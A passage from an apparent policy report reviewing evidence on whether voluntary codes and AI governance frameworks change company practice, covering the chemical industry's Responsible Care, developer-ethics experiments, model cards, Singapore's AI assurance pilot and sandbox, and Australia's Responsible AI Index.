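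The proper procedure often gets in the way of the work, so enforcing it strictly would make an organization less efficient. But the organization would lose support if it openly dropped the procedure, so it keeps the procedure and avoids looking closely at whether anyone follows it. Meyer and Rowan wrote that people rely on "a logic of confidence and good faith" instead of inspection.

A company can adopt a rule sincerely and still change little about how it develops its products. It might set up an AI review board because its competitors have one and its clients ask about it. The board members and product teams are sincere, but the board cannot delay a launch, and no one asks how often it has changed a product. King and Lenox describe a more calculating version, in which a weak industry code acts as a "smoke screen." The code makes good and bad firms look alike, and after an accident a member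 can say that it was following accepted practice.

If companies were decoupling, policies, boards and pledges would spread without a matching change in what employees do, especially where outsiders cannot look. Decoupling would poorly describe companies that changed costly practices no outsider could observe.

### Responsible Care

The standard test of these ideas is King and Lenox's study of Responsible Care, a program of the American chemical industry. The industry's trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA), created the program in 1989, after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and turned public opinion against the whole industry. Every CMA member had to adopt ten principles and six codes containing over 100 management practices. For instance, the codes required "ongoing reduction" of waste but set no amount, so a company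 could comply by using less office paper. One CMA board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist." Members assessed themselves each year, and the CMA did not require outside checks. At the time of the study, it had never expelled a member for falling short.

King and Lenox studied 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 chemical firms, using the plants' legally required reports of toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996. Of these firms, 130 were in the program in 1990 and 160 in 1996. Members were large, so they owned about a third of the facilities. King and Lenox compared them with the rest of the industry. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. Then they estimated what a plant of a given size and type would normally emit in a given year, and scored each plant by how far its emissions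 were above or below that level.

Firms that polluted more than similar firms were more likely to be members, as were large and well-known firms. Signaling predicts the opposite. The pattern makes more sense if members wanted protection, either from the industry's bad reputation or from scrutiny of their own plants.

After 1990, members of Responsible Care improved more slowly than non-members relative to the industry. The difference was statistically significant in the main analysis, but not when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms. That stricter method depends mainly on the few firms that joined or left during the period, so it could easily miss a real effect. The study is good evidence that Responsible Care did not speed up its members' improvement, but much weaker evidence that it slowed them down.

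The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period. Non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points after 1990, while members' rose by less than 2. King and Lenox suggest that the program may have helped by drawing public attention to the firms outside it, a benefit that would not show up in their comparison of members with non-members.

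Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, reached a harsher conclusion with data up to 2001. After correcting for the kind of firm that joins, they estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants. But their *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013) found that membership reduced accidents. The two results are compatible because an accident damages the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while much of the harm from routine pollution falls on other people. A code that mainly teaches companies what to do would help with accidents but do little about pollution.

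### Whether outside audits make the difference

King and Lenox suspected that punishment by informed outsiders was missing. Studies of ISO 14001, whose certified members undergo outside audits, seem to support them. Potoski and Prakash examined 3,709 American facilities subject to clean air rules, 151 of which were certified by the end of 2001. They estimated that joining cut the time a facility spent in violation by about 7 percentage points, or 25 days a year. The raw difference was much smaller, with certified facilities in violation 11.4% of the time and the others 12.5%. Most of the estimated effect therefore comes from the statistical correction for which facilities chose to join, so the estimate is only as reliable as that correction. Potoski and Prakash also had no direct evidence that the audits were responsible, and they present that explanation as a conjecture.

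*Resolving Information Asymmetries in Markets*, a study of thousands of American factories, found that companies with better environmental records were more likely to adopt ISO 14001 and improved further after adopting it. Signaling theory predicts this when someone checks the claims. However, the size and significance of the results varied considerably with the choice of comparison group. Evidence on certification more broadly is mixed. *The Evidence Base for Environmental and Socioeconomic Impacts of "Sustainable" Certification*, a review of schemes for certifying goods, found only 14 studies with credible methods, 6 of which found benefits.

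ISO 14001 and Responsible Care differ in many ways besides auditing. A better test of auditing came in 2005, when Responsible Care made outside certification mandatory. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible average effect of certification on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) studied 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents. These results seriously weaken the view that adding an auditor fixes a weak program.

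The badge model suggests one reason, which is that an audit raises the chance of detection, but the expected penalty stays close to zero if the penalty itself is close to zero. King later wrote, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that effective programs rely on impartial evaluation and on either pressure from non-governmental organizations or the threat of regulation. What the auditor checks also matters, because a certifier could truthfully confirm that a chemical company had all the required management practices while its emissions stayed the same.

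Auditors may also have reasons not to find problems. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo et al. (2013) ran a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid their own environmental auditors. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate pollution, but the researchers found that the true figure was 59%. When the researchers changed the auditors' incentives to reward accuracy, the reports became more truthful and the plants polluted less. So audits can change behavior, at least where there is a legal limit to enforce. Singapore's accredited AI testers work under a system closer to Gujarat's old one, and they have no legal limit to measure against.

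### What each explanation predicts for AI

Responsible Care is a code the chemical industry wrote for itself, but the same five explanations also give testable predictions for AI frameworks and for the older voluntary codes in finance and data protection.

| Explanation | Experiments on developers | Companies' public documents | Codes in finance and data protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower cost of knowing what to do | Specific guidance changes decisions even when nobody is watching | Companies start doing what the guidance spells out and leave vague advice alone | Conduct improves where the recommended practice also benefits the company |
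| Signaling to customers | Guidance has little effect on decisions that no customer will see | Careful companies publish evidence that careless ones would find costly to match | Members are better than non-members from the start, but only where someone checks claims |
| Club benefits | No clear prediction, because individual developers have no shared name to protect | Companies keep promises better when a group can remove them for breaking one | Programs that expel members outperform programs that don't |
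| Regulatory threat | Guidance works better when developers expect a law to follow | Promises multiply while bills are pending and lapse after they fail | Large firms join first, and effort drops when the threat ends |
| Decoupling | Developers endorse the guidance and decide as before | Policies are common and evidence of practice is rare | Membership grows while outcomes stay the same |

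## Experiments on whether written codes change developers' decisions

Random assignment deals with the selection effect. If a coin toss decides which developers see a written code, careful and careless people should be spread about evenly between the groups, and a large gap in their later decisions is probably due to the code. Researchers have run only a few such experiments on software developers, and the participants were individual engineers rather than companies.

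### The ACM code and eleven dilemmas

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the world's largest computing society, describes its code of ethics as a basis for ethical decision making. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested that claim on 63 undergraduates from a software engineering course and 105 American professionals with at least five years' experience. All read a scenario in which they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half, chosen at random, read that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. The others read that it rested on the ACM code, and saw a short version of the code with a link to the full text.

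Everyone then read 11 vignettes and, for each, chose between two actions or answered "unsure." Seven vignettes came from dilemmas that programmers had posted on an online forum or from a recent lawsuit, and four came from an earlier study of corporate codes. In one vignette, a developer must choose between staying late at work and taking the company's code home on a personal drive.

The code made no statistically significant difference on any vignette, among either students or professionals. Some students might have skipped the code, so the researchers repeated the analysis without those who had neither opened the full text nor spent 30 seconds on the company description. This excluded only two people and did not change the results.

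One vignette resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software in diesel cars detected an official inspection and cut pollution until it was over. Participants decided whether they would build test-evading software of this kind:

| Group | Would build it | Unsure | Would not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals, with the code | 21 of 49 (43%) | 1 | 27 |
| Professionals, without the code | 21 of 56 (38%) | 3 | 32 |
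| Students, with the code | 5 of 29 (17%) | 1 | 23 |
| Students, without the code | 7 of 34 (21%) | 3 | 24 |

The published results label the two options only A and B, but the counts show that A was the option to build the software. Of the 63 students, 47 chose B and only 16 chose A. All 19 students who recalled the Volkswagen scandal chose not to build it, which is more than the number who chose A, so B must be the option not to build.

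Of the 105 professionals, 100 said that ethical behavior was probably or definitely important for success in an organization, and 42 would have built the software, so at least 37 gave both answers. This looks like an individual version of decoupling, although some of them may not have seen the vignette as an ethical question.

### What the result can and cannot rule out

The study was too small to reliably detect a modest effect. Suppose 40% of professionals would build the software without the code, which is close to the rate in the study. With groups of 49 and 56, the standard error of the difference between them is the square root of 0.4 × 0.6 × (1/49 + 1/56), or about 9.6 percentage points. An effect must be about 2.8 standard errors, or 27 points here, for a study to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. The code would have had to cut the share of willing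 professionals from 40% to about 13%. The researchers also corrected for testing 11 vignettes at once, so the effect would have had to be even larger.

A code that cut the share from 40% to 30% would be well worth having, since it costs almost nothing to hand out. A study of this size would miss that effect more than 80% of the time. Detecting it reliably would take about 350 people in each group.

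The professionals' answers on this vignette are consistent with the code having lowered willingness by as much as 13 points or raised it by as much as 24. This is good evidence against a dramatic improvement, but a smaller, useful improvement is still possible. The largest gap among professionals was on an intellectual property vignette, where 35 of the 49 who saw the code chose option A, compared with 28 of the 56 who did not see it. This 21-point gap was not statistically significant.

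The headline of NC State's 2018 press release, *Code of Ethics Doesn't Influence Decisions of Software Developers*, goes further than the data. Murphy-Hill's statement in the release that the team was "unable to find any effect" is more accurate.

The comparison was also narrow. The control group had read about strong ethical standards, so the study measured what the text of the code added to a general appeal to ethics. It did not test training, software tools, a manager who asks about the code, or an audit. It recorded what people said they would do, in a situation where doing the right thing required no sacrifice.

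Earlier research on codes in other fields has produced mixed results. McNamara and colleagues cite six studies that found fewer unethical decisions where there was a code and two that found no significant effect, one of which was the study of business students they were replicating. They also cite a study of information systems employees in which codes did little to prevent computer misuse and people's tendency to deny responsibility mattered more.

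Knowing about the Volkswagen scandal, however, was associated with different answers. None of the 19 students who mentioned it would build the test-evading software, compared with 12 of the other 44 (27%), a statistically significant difference. But knowledge of the scandal was not randomly assigned. Students who follow such news may be more careful anyway, or they may have recognized the story and known which answer looked bad.

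### Stories, reminders and technical guides

*I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (Nahar, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a later experiment that assigned stories at random. The researchers began by observing a technology organization that had written templates and training for responsible AI (RAI), which its data scientists largely ignored. One said she would use the assessment templates only if someone made her, and another team filled them in afterwards to show clients that it had complied.

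The researchers then recruited 29 practitioners. They advertised the study as being about evaluating machine learning in general, so that it wouldn't attract only people who already cared about ethics. Each participant filled in two fairness sections of Microsoft's responsible AI assessment for a project of their own. They did the first section without help. For the second, they were randomly assigned to read either plain or vivid AI-generated stories about harm their system might cause. In one vivid story, a maintenance system learns that few people use a building's accessibility elevator and keeps postponing repairs, until the elevator traps the one disabled employee who depends on it.

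Participants with plain stories spent 7.5 minutes on the first section and 8.3 minutes on the second, while those with vivid stories went from 5.4 minutes to 16.6. In the second section, the vivid-story group added an average of 1.38 new categories of harm, compared with 0.31 for the plain-story group. The kind of story explained about half of the variation in new categories that the other measured factors did not explain, which is a very large effect.

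Both groups used the same template, so the experiment does not show whether the template itself changed anything. It does suggest that people can fill in an assessment quickly and learn little from it, and that what accompanies the form matters a great deal. It is much less clear whether the extra thought led to different systems. Two months later the researchers wrote to 25 participants, and nine replied. All six from the vivid-story group described changes to their work, such as recruiting a more diverse group of people for data collection, but none of the three from the plain-story group did. Nahar and colleagues acknowledge that self-reports from nine volunteers are weak evidence.

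*Farsight* (2024) supports the same conclusion. It tested three groups of 14 people. Two groups used different versions of a tool that warns people about possible harms while they build AI prototypes, and the third used a written guide to envisioning harms. Users of either version of the tool could foresee significantly more harms on their own afterwards, but the harms were on average no more likely or severe. This test compared each group with its own earlier performance, which is weaker evidence than a direct comparison between the tool and the guide.

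The outcome in both experiments was a list of harms. In *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) instead measured the models that engineers built, so their study is on the fourth rung of the ladder, a changed system. About 400 machine learning engineers each wrote an algorithm to predict people's mathematics scores from details on a job application, then used it to predict the scores of 20,000 new people. Around 80% of the engineers were in a university bootcamp and did the task as a graded assignment. The rest were freelancers.

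The researchers randomly assigned the engineers to four groups. The control group received training data that left out some kinds of people, much as the lender's data leave out applicants whom loan officers rejected. A second group received data without this flaw. A third received the flawed data and a short, non-technical reminder that algorithms can be biased. The fourth received the flawed data, the reminder and a jargon-free paper on how to correct for the missing people.

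The reminder made predictions more accurate, mainly by making them less erratic rather than less biased. Engineers who understood the technical paper reduced bias, but most didn't understand it, and the group given the paper wrote worse algorithms than the group given only the reminder. The published summary doesn't report the sizes of these effects. Better data helped most, and about a third of its benefit came from engineers working harder when they had good data.

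This weakens the case that companies mainly need to be told what to do. The paper was specific, free and written for the people who had to use it, and most of them still failed to apply it. The success of those who understood it is encouraging, but they were not a random group and may have been better engineers. A government that publishes a technical guide might achieve more by helping companies use it, or by improving the data they can train on. However, many of these engineers were early in their careers, and an experienced team with a month to work on the problem might do much better.

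### Whether users reward a documented model

A company might also follow a voluntary practice because customers reward it. Liang, Rajani and colleagues tested this in *What's documented in AI?* (2024) using model cards, which describe how a model was built, what it is for and where it fails. On Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, 32,111 of 74,970 models had a card in October 2022, and these models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. That figure alone is weak evidence that cards increase downloads, because the developers of popular models have more reason to write one.

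So the researchers added cards themselves. They picked 42 fairly popular models with no card or a very short one, and a Hugging Face employee wrote a detailed card for each. The cards averaged about 600 words and took 40 minutes each to write. In a difference-in-differences analysis, the researchers measured the change in these models' weekly downloads from the three weeks before the new cards to the three weeks after, then subtracted the change among 92 similar models that got no new card. They drew the comparison models at random but did not describe assigning the cards at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

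The researchers added the cards in two batches, a week apart. Downloads of the 26 models in the first batch rose by 2.2%, almost the same as the 2.4% rise among the comparison models. Downloads of the 16 models in the second batch rose by 29.0% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while the comparison models showed no significant change.

With so few models, chance is at least as good an explanation for the first batch's result as the Thanksgiving holiday, which Liang and colleagues suggest may have hidden an effect. Thanksgiving fell on November 24 that year, within the three weeks after each batch, and the holiday should also have reduced downloads of the comparison models. The researchers call for larger randomized studies.

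If the 29% figure were right, 40 minutes of writing would be worthwhile for any developer who wants users. But the extra downloads might come from the card's instructions for using the model rather than its description of the model's flaws, which gives people no reason to download it. Developers seem to write with this in mind. Of the existing cards, 74.3% described the model's training, but only 17.4% discussed its limitations and 15.4% its evaluation. Rewarding documentation with downloads could therefore lead developers to write detailed instructions while disclosing few flaws.

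### From engineers to companies

Experiments are rare in this field. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 empirical studies from 2019 to August 2025. Interviews were the main method in 106 of them, and only two used controlled experiments. Only nine of the 161 studies included participants from Asia, so this research provides little evidence about companies in Singapore.

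Researchers who build tools for responsible AI seldom check whether the tools work. Berman, Goyal and Madaio (2024), in *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools*, examined 37 publications about 27 such tools, including checklists, documentation templates and fairness software. Most evaluations tested whether people found the tool easy to use, and only four publications directly discussed whether it was effective. The evaluations also tended to study one person working alone, whereas an engineer at a company who finds a problem may need a manager's permission to spend time on it.

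Some Volkswagen engineers objected to management about the test-evading software, but the cars went on sale anyway. A code that changed every engineer's answer to the vignette might therefore still not have changed the product. A framework could also work without altering any engineer's opinions, by giving managers a reason to fund testing.

No published experiment appears to have tested a national AI framework on companies. Singapore's testing pilot did not assign companies at random. A trial could randomize help with using a framework, though not access to the framework, because anyone can read it. If more companies applied for free testing support than a government could serve, the government could choose among them by lottery, have outsiders inspect both groups over the next year, and then help the rest. Duflo's experiment with auditors in Gujarat shows that randomizing among real companies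 is feasible.

Finding enough companies is the harder problem. In the earlier invented example, the share of participating firms that test for bias rose from 70% to 80%. A trial would need about 290 firms in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that rise, far more than IMDA heard from when it revised its framework for agents.

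## What companies in pilots and surveys report about themselves

Without a trial, most evidence about real companies comes from the companies themselves. They volunteer for a government pilot and describe it afterwards, or their executives answer a survey. These accounts could show that a company changed its system, but the organizers rarely publish what was changed.

### Singapore's participation figures

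Singapore has published several participation figures since 2020, and they count quite different things.

| Date | Figure | What an organization had done to be counted |
|---|---|---|
| January 2020 | Over 15 organizations | Taken up the first framework, or "aligned" with it |
| January 2020 | Over 60 organizations | Contributed to the self-assessment guide, ISAGO |
| May 2025 | 17 deployers and 16 testing firms | Taken part in a testing pilot |
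| 2025 | 200 organizations | Joined the AI Verify Foundation |
| May 2026 | Over 60 companies | Given feedback on the framework for AI agents |
| May 2026 | 30 applications | Not a count of organizations; outside firms had tested these applications |

The first figure comes from IMDA's 2020 press release *Singapore and World Economic Forum driving AI Adoption and Innovation*, whose headline states that fifteen global companies had taken up the framework. A footnote has the more careful wording "takeup and alignment from over fifteen organisations", one of which was a polytechnic. A bank whose controls already matched the framework could count as aligned without changing anything. The list includes DBS, HSBC, Mastercard and Visa, which probably had such controls already.

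Neither group of 60 is a count of users. Google and Microsoft helped with ISAGO, for example, but this doesn't show that they use it. A company can help write a guide because it wants to influence the wording.

When Singapore released the first AI Verify toolkit in 2022, it also published comments from 11 organizations in IMDA's *Annex A*. Most of the comments are praise. The founder of X0PA.AI comes closest to reporting a change. She wrote that working on the toolkit had enabled the company to bring some best practices into its existing governance processes, but she didn't name any.

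AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?*, part of its account of the 2025 pilot, gives the figure of 200 members. The foundation's *What Our General Members Say* lists members' reasons for joining. Some members are likely users of the tools, such as the insurer AIA and the mining company BHP. Many others sell AI testing, security or governance services, so membership is also marketing for them.

None of these documents contains a count of completed AI Verify reports or of companies that have run the toolkit. The Foundation may not know either number, since companies run the toolkit privately.

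### The 2025 assurance pilot

The most detailed evidence comes from the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which began in February 2025. Its organizers, IMDA and the Foundation, paired 17 organizations that had generative AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms. About half of the 33 were based in Singapore and the rest in eight other jurisdictions, according to the Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025). An outside firm had to run technical tests on each application, so completing a process checklist was not enough to take part.

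Sixteen of the 17 applications were already live, although seven of those were in beta or open only to selected users. The pilot therefore came too late to affect most launch decisions and could only lead companies to fix or withdraw what they had already released.

Twelve applications were for employees and five for the public, and in 12 cases a person was in the loop. Five of the participants were building products for business clients, so the pilot included some developers, but they built applications rather than the underlying models.

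Inaccurate output was the most common concern, listed for 15 applications. Unsafe content and breaches of industry rules or company policy were each listed for nine. Unfair bias was listed for five, including MIND Interview's tool for screening job candidates, where the tester compared outcomes by sex and race.

Testers found little use for standard benchmarks except to check for general problems such as toxic content. A standard benchmark can't test whether a chatbot correctly answers questions about one bank's internal manual. Testers instead wrote questions for the particular application, simulated unusual users, or attacked the system. To judge the answers, they used human reviewers and language models, each in 13 or 14 of the tests.

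Finding suitable test data was the most common difficulty, reported in 13 of the 17 cases. Choosing a metric was also hard. For example, a "faithfulness" score may measure whether the source document supports an answer, or only whether the document doesn't contradict it. An answer that includes a made-up detail the document doesn't address would fail the first test but pass the second.

Many of the tests took 50 to 100 hours of work over two to four weeks, and most used a few hundred test cases. That many cases is enough to find common failures but not rare ones. If an application gives a dangerous answer once in 1,000 times, 300 random test cases have only a 26% chance of including even one. In a guest essay in the pilot report, Safeer Mohiuddin of the testing firm Guardrails AI estimates that testers need about 10,000 prompts to be 99.99% confident of catching a failure that occurs 0.01%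 of the time. But 10,000 random prompts have only a 63% chance of triggering such a failure, and reaching 99.99% would take about 92,000. The correction strengthens Mohiuddin's argument that testers should look for likely failures instead of sampling at random.

IMDA and the Foundation did not ask to see the test results, so they published no figures on how many applications did badly or how many companies fixed them.

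### A hospital and an airport

Changi General Hospital, a large public hospital in Singapore, had built an application that summarizes colonoscopy and tissue reports and uses American guidelines to recommend when the patient should return. The hospital hoped eventually to use it without a person checking every summary, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Medical Report Summarisation* (2025). The hospital worried that the application might get facts wrong, such as the number of polyps, or depart from the guidelines in its advice. It also doubted whether the automated score it used to grade the summaries agreed with expert judgment.

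The testing firm SoftServe checked the application's facts and recommendations separately. It compared eight facts the application extracted from each report with correct answers prepared by the hospital's staff and medical experts. It also wrote the guidelines as a computer program to check whether each recommendation followed from the facts. The test used about 100 anonymized past reports and took the two teams roughly 30 hours.

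The scores are confidential, but two of the findings are public. The application sometimes made the right recommendation after getting a fact wrong, because different facts can lead to the same advice. Testing only the recommendations would have missed those errors, and the same mistake might have led to the wrong advice for another patient. Extracting the facts one at a time also appeared to be significantly more accurate than extracting them all at once, which suggests redesigning the application to work that way.

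It is unclear whether the hospital redesigned the application. The case study ends with suggestions, such as attaching a confidence score to each fact and quoting the passage it came from. The only change it describes is an edit to the prompt that put the output into a format the test scripts could read. The sample was also small for a tool meant to work without routine checking. Even if the application had made no mistakes in 100 reports, its true error rate could have been as high as about 3%.

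Two firms tested AskMax, Changi Airport's chatbot, which answers travelers' questions about topics such as check-in, shops and transport. According to AI Verify Foundation's *AskMax* (2025), the airport worried about harmful answers, invented facts and over-refusal (declining to answer reasonable questions).

PRISM Eval, from Paris, sent about 27,000 hostile prompts covering six kinds of harmful content, such as hate and illegal activities. A language model scored each reply from −2, a complete refusal, to +4, detailed harmful information, and a score of 3 or more counted as a successful attack. Guardrails AI, from San Francisco, simulated about 100 conversations on each topic the chatbot covers. It used three automated judges, one each for invented facts, toxic language and over-refusal. The judges needed three or four rounds of adjustment before they matched the airport's criteria.

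PRISM Eval's plan was to measure a baseline, make improvements, and measure again, which could show whether the system had changed. But the Foundation published neither the scores nor a list of improvements, so readers can't tell what the airport changed or whether it helped. There was also no accepted standard for how robust a public chatbot should be, and the airport judged the results by its own expectations.

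In Guardrails AI's *Testing Changi Airport's Chatbot* (2025), Joe Chiu, a vice president at the airport, later said the firm's risk report had highlighted areas that "need further improvements". Although the comment appears on the tester's own marketing page, it is good evidence that the airport learned something. It doesn't show that anyone made the improvements.

The same gap appears in the case of a developer, Tookitaki, which sells banks an assistant for investigating possible money laundering. AI Verify Foundation's *FinMate* (2025) describes how the testing firm Resaro checked 400 of the assistant's written summaries and sent its chatbot 300 queries. It had to use synthetic data because no real client data was available. The main lesson was that developers should design systems for testing from the start, with thorough logs. The case study contains no scores and doesn't mention a later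 version with better logs.

### What the case studies can establish

The case studies are good evidence that outside testing is feasible, though companies often object that it is impractical or too expensive. A hospital and a testing firm can examine a clinical application in about 30 hours without exposing patients' identities. The cases also show what testers learned, and Singapore included some of those lessons in its own guidance. The clearest change after the pilot may have been that the government set up the accreditation program participants had asked for.

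It is much harder to establish how much testing these companies would have paid for anyway, because there is no comparison group. Changi General Hospital was already experimenting with automated evaluation before it joined, and AskMax already had filters on its inputs and outputs. A company that invites outside testers to attack its live chatbot is also probably more careful than average.

Still, some of the tests probably would not have happened in those months without the pilot, because the Foundation introduced some of the deployers to their testers. That would be at least a one-time change in practice. There are also a few signs that companies kept testing after the pilot ended, which would be a lasting change. Synapxe, Singapore's national health technology agency, had AIDX Tech test its health chatbot in the pilot. It then signed a memorandum with the same firm on identifying AI risks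 in healthcare, according to Synapxe's *AI Accelerate 2025* (2025). A memorandum is only a written commitment, but Synapxe would have had less reason to sign one if it had found the testing useless.

IMDA could learn far more from the next round by adding two questions to its case studies. Before the test, it could ask each company what testing it had already planned, and six months later, what the company had changed.

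### The sandbox that followed

IMDA and the Foundation turned the pilot into a permanent program, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, in July 2025. By May 2026, it had supported tests of 30 applications from 14 sectors, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026). That total probably includes the pilot's 17, since the latest group had 13 pairs of deployers and testers. The Foundation's website still showed 30 in December 2026.

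The newer applications include a recruitment agent, a legal research tool, and a chatbot that gives children emotional support. Three of the pilot's 17 deployers returned, each with a different tester. Changi General Hospital brought a chatbot that answers junior doctors' questions about clinical guidelines, and the technology company NCS brought a career guidance assistant. Fourtitude, which builds customer service chatbots for Malaysian clients, had one tested again. A second test takes work, so returning for one is better evidence of a changed habit than a favorable quote. But three is a small share of the group, and the others may have continued testing privately.

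Few results from the sandbox concern changes to systems. Fourtitude and its tester, Dynamo AI, looked for answers that could offend people over religion, royalty, politics or race. According to AI Verify Foundation's *AI Assurance Reflections, Insights and Readiness for 2026* (2025), they learned that a company can't simply copy safeguards from one application to another.

The terms of the sandbox affect who joins. The Foundation introduces deployers to testers, who then choose their partners through commercial discussions. Participants must finish the tests and a case study within three months, and the Foundation features them on its website and at events, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox*. OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026) states that participants receive no regulatory approval and that each application must add something new to what IMDA and the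 Foundation already know. This is a sensible way to learn about testing, but it favors unusual applications and companies that want publicity. The 30 cases are therefore weak evidence of how a typical company in Singapore tests its AI.

### What executives say in surveys

Surveys can reach companies that would never volunteer for a pilot. In March and April 2025, the consulting firm EY surveyed 975 senior executives in 21 countries, all from organizations with over $1 billion in annual revenue. In Singapore, 43% said they were actively investing in governance frameworks for the risks of emerging AI technologies, compared with 50% worldwide, according to EY's *AI adoption outpaces governance as risk awareness among the C-suite remains low* (2025).

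Only 30 of the executives were from Singapore, so 43% is 13 people. Two more giving the same answer would have matched the global figure. Even if EY had chosen the 30 at random from all such executives, the 95% margin of error would be about 18 percentage points either way, so the true figure could be anywhere from 25% to 61%. The survey therefore can't show whether large companies in Singapore invest more or less in governance than companies elsewhere.

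Executives may also overrate their own companies. All 30 said their organizations had integrated AI across most or all initiatives, or were doing so. In an EY study a few months earlier, only 30% of respondents in Singapore had rolled out AI in critical workflows, even selectively, and the other 70% were still running pilots. That study also included less senior managers, and EY suggests the two groups may understand integration differently.

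EY repeated the survey later in 2025, again with 30 executives from Singapore. According to EY's *Organizations advancing responsible AI governance linked to better business outcomes* (2025), 71% of the Singapore executives said they had formal, organization-wide policies for AI agents, compared with 60% worldwide. Fewer than 30 people probably answered this question, since no whole number out of 30 gives 71%. EY also asked executives to identify the right controls for five AI risks. On average, only 7% in Singapore and 12% worldwide answered correctly. This result is a reason to doubt the executives' accounts of how well their companies control AI, though they may have experts who know the answers. EY sells advice on AI governance, so it benefits from finding that companies need help.

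### Australia's pilot and its Responsible AI Index

Australia also began with a pilot. *Businesses to trial Australian government's AI principles* (Global Government Forum, 2019) lists five companies that agreed in November 2019 to test the government's eight voluntary AI Ethics Principles: Microsoft, Telstra, National Australia Bank, Commonwealth Bank and the software firm Flamingo AI. Commonwealth Bank (2021), which later counted six participants, used the pilot to explain how it had used AI in designing Bill Sense, a feature of its banking app. Its chief decision scientist called the work "incredibly valuable" but did not mention any change to the feature. Because the bank was describing a feature it had already designed, its account can show that the principles are usable, but not that they influenced the design.

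The Responsible AI Index is more useful because the survey is repeated and covers specific practices. The market research firm Fifth Quadrant has published it four times since 2021, and the government's National AI Centre sponsors it. The *Australian Responsible AI Index 2025* (2025) reports an online survey of 418 people who help decide their organization's AI strategy. Their organizations all had at least 20 employees and were using or introducing AI.

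Respondents agreed with general statements much more readily than they reported specific practices. Western Independent's *AI accountability in business* (2024) reports that 78% of businesses in the 2024 index agreed with statements about responsible AI, but only 29% had put the practices in place. In the 2025 survey, about 80% agreed that they had a timely process for people to challenge the use or outcomes of their AI systems, but only 36% said they had developed a formal process for challenging AI-driven decisions. Some may have an informal process, but it is more likely that many agreed with a pleasant-sounding statement and then answered the specific question more carefully.

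The size of such gaps depends on which questions are compared. Fifth Quadrant reports a 35-point gap for human oversight, because 58% were highly confident in their mechanisms for human control or intervention but only 23% had specific oversight measures. But the 23% refers to measures designed for AI systems that learn or act autonomously, and many organizations may not have such systems. Another 2025 question is a closer match. It was about mechanisms for human intervention in critical AI decisions, which 37% had, and using it reduces the gap to 21 points.

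The overall score can also overstate what organizations have done, because it gives credit for plans. Each of 45 practices earns two points if the organization has implemented it and one point if it only plans to. An organization that had implemented nothing but planned to do everything would score 50 out of 100, which is above the 2025 average of 43 and high enough for Fifth Quadrant to classify it as "Implementing".

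Almost 250 organizations assessed themselves with an online version of the index and averaged 44, nearly the same as the survey sample, according to Fifth Quadrant's *Most Australian AI has no safety net*. Fifth Quadrant takes this as a sign that 44 is a fair reading of the whole country, but the match may be partly a coincidence because the two groups were quite different. In the self-assessment, 31% of organizations were in the lowest category and 21% in the highest, compared with 17% and 12% in the survey. Also, 53% had engaged their leadership on responsible AI, compared with 28% in the survey. Both groups were weak on oversight for autonomous systems, at 17% and 23%. This agreement is more convincing because it concerns a specific practice.

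Organizations that use AI standards tend to score higher. Every organization in the top category had at least one standard or guideline in place, compared with 81% in the lowest. Fifth Quadrant suggests that standards lead to the higher scores, but larger and more experienced organizations also score higher, and they are more likely to have staff who know about standards.

The index comes close to a before-and-after measurement of a national framework. Australia published its Voluntary AI Safety Standard in September 2024, and by April and May 2025, 33% of respondents said their organization had it in place. If each of those organizations had newly adopted five of the 45 practices, the average score would have risen by nearly 4 points. Instead it fell from 44 in 2024 to 43 in 2025, a difference small enough to be chance. The share of practices in place also barely changed. Organizations had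 adopted an average of 12 of 38 practices, or 32%, in Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2024* (2024), and the 2025 averages for each category imply about 14 of 45, again 32%.

This is some evidence against a large, quick effect and suggests that many organizations claimed to follow the standard without doing much more than before. But a few months is a short time to change how a company works, and Fifth Quadrant added practices to the list between the two surveys. The 2025 sample also had more newcomers to AI. Organizations that had used AI for less than four years scored 42, compared with 54 for more experienced ones, so the newcomers could have hidden improvement among the rest. Surveying the same organizations every year would show whether their practices had improved.

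## What companies' published documents show about promises kept and broken

Outsiders can check what a company has published, unlike most of what its executives say in surveys. Some researchers have searched the disclosures of thousands of companies for any mention of a framework. Others have searched published documents for evidence that a few leading developers kept their promises to governments.

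### How many companies name a framework

The broadest search is Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026), which covers 2,972 companies. The researchers collected annual reports, governance web pages and privacy policies, then had a language model fill in a questionnaire about each company, using only what the documents explicitly stated. Analysts spot-checked at least 10% of the sample, and companies could correct or add to their entries. The researchers favored companies with high market values and many employees. Only about a fifth of the sample is in information technology or communications, so most companies in it probably deploy AI rather than develop it.

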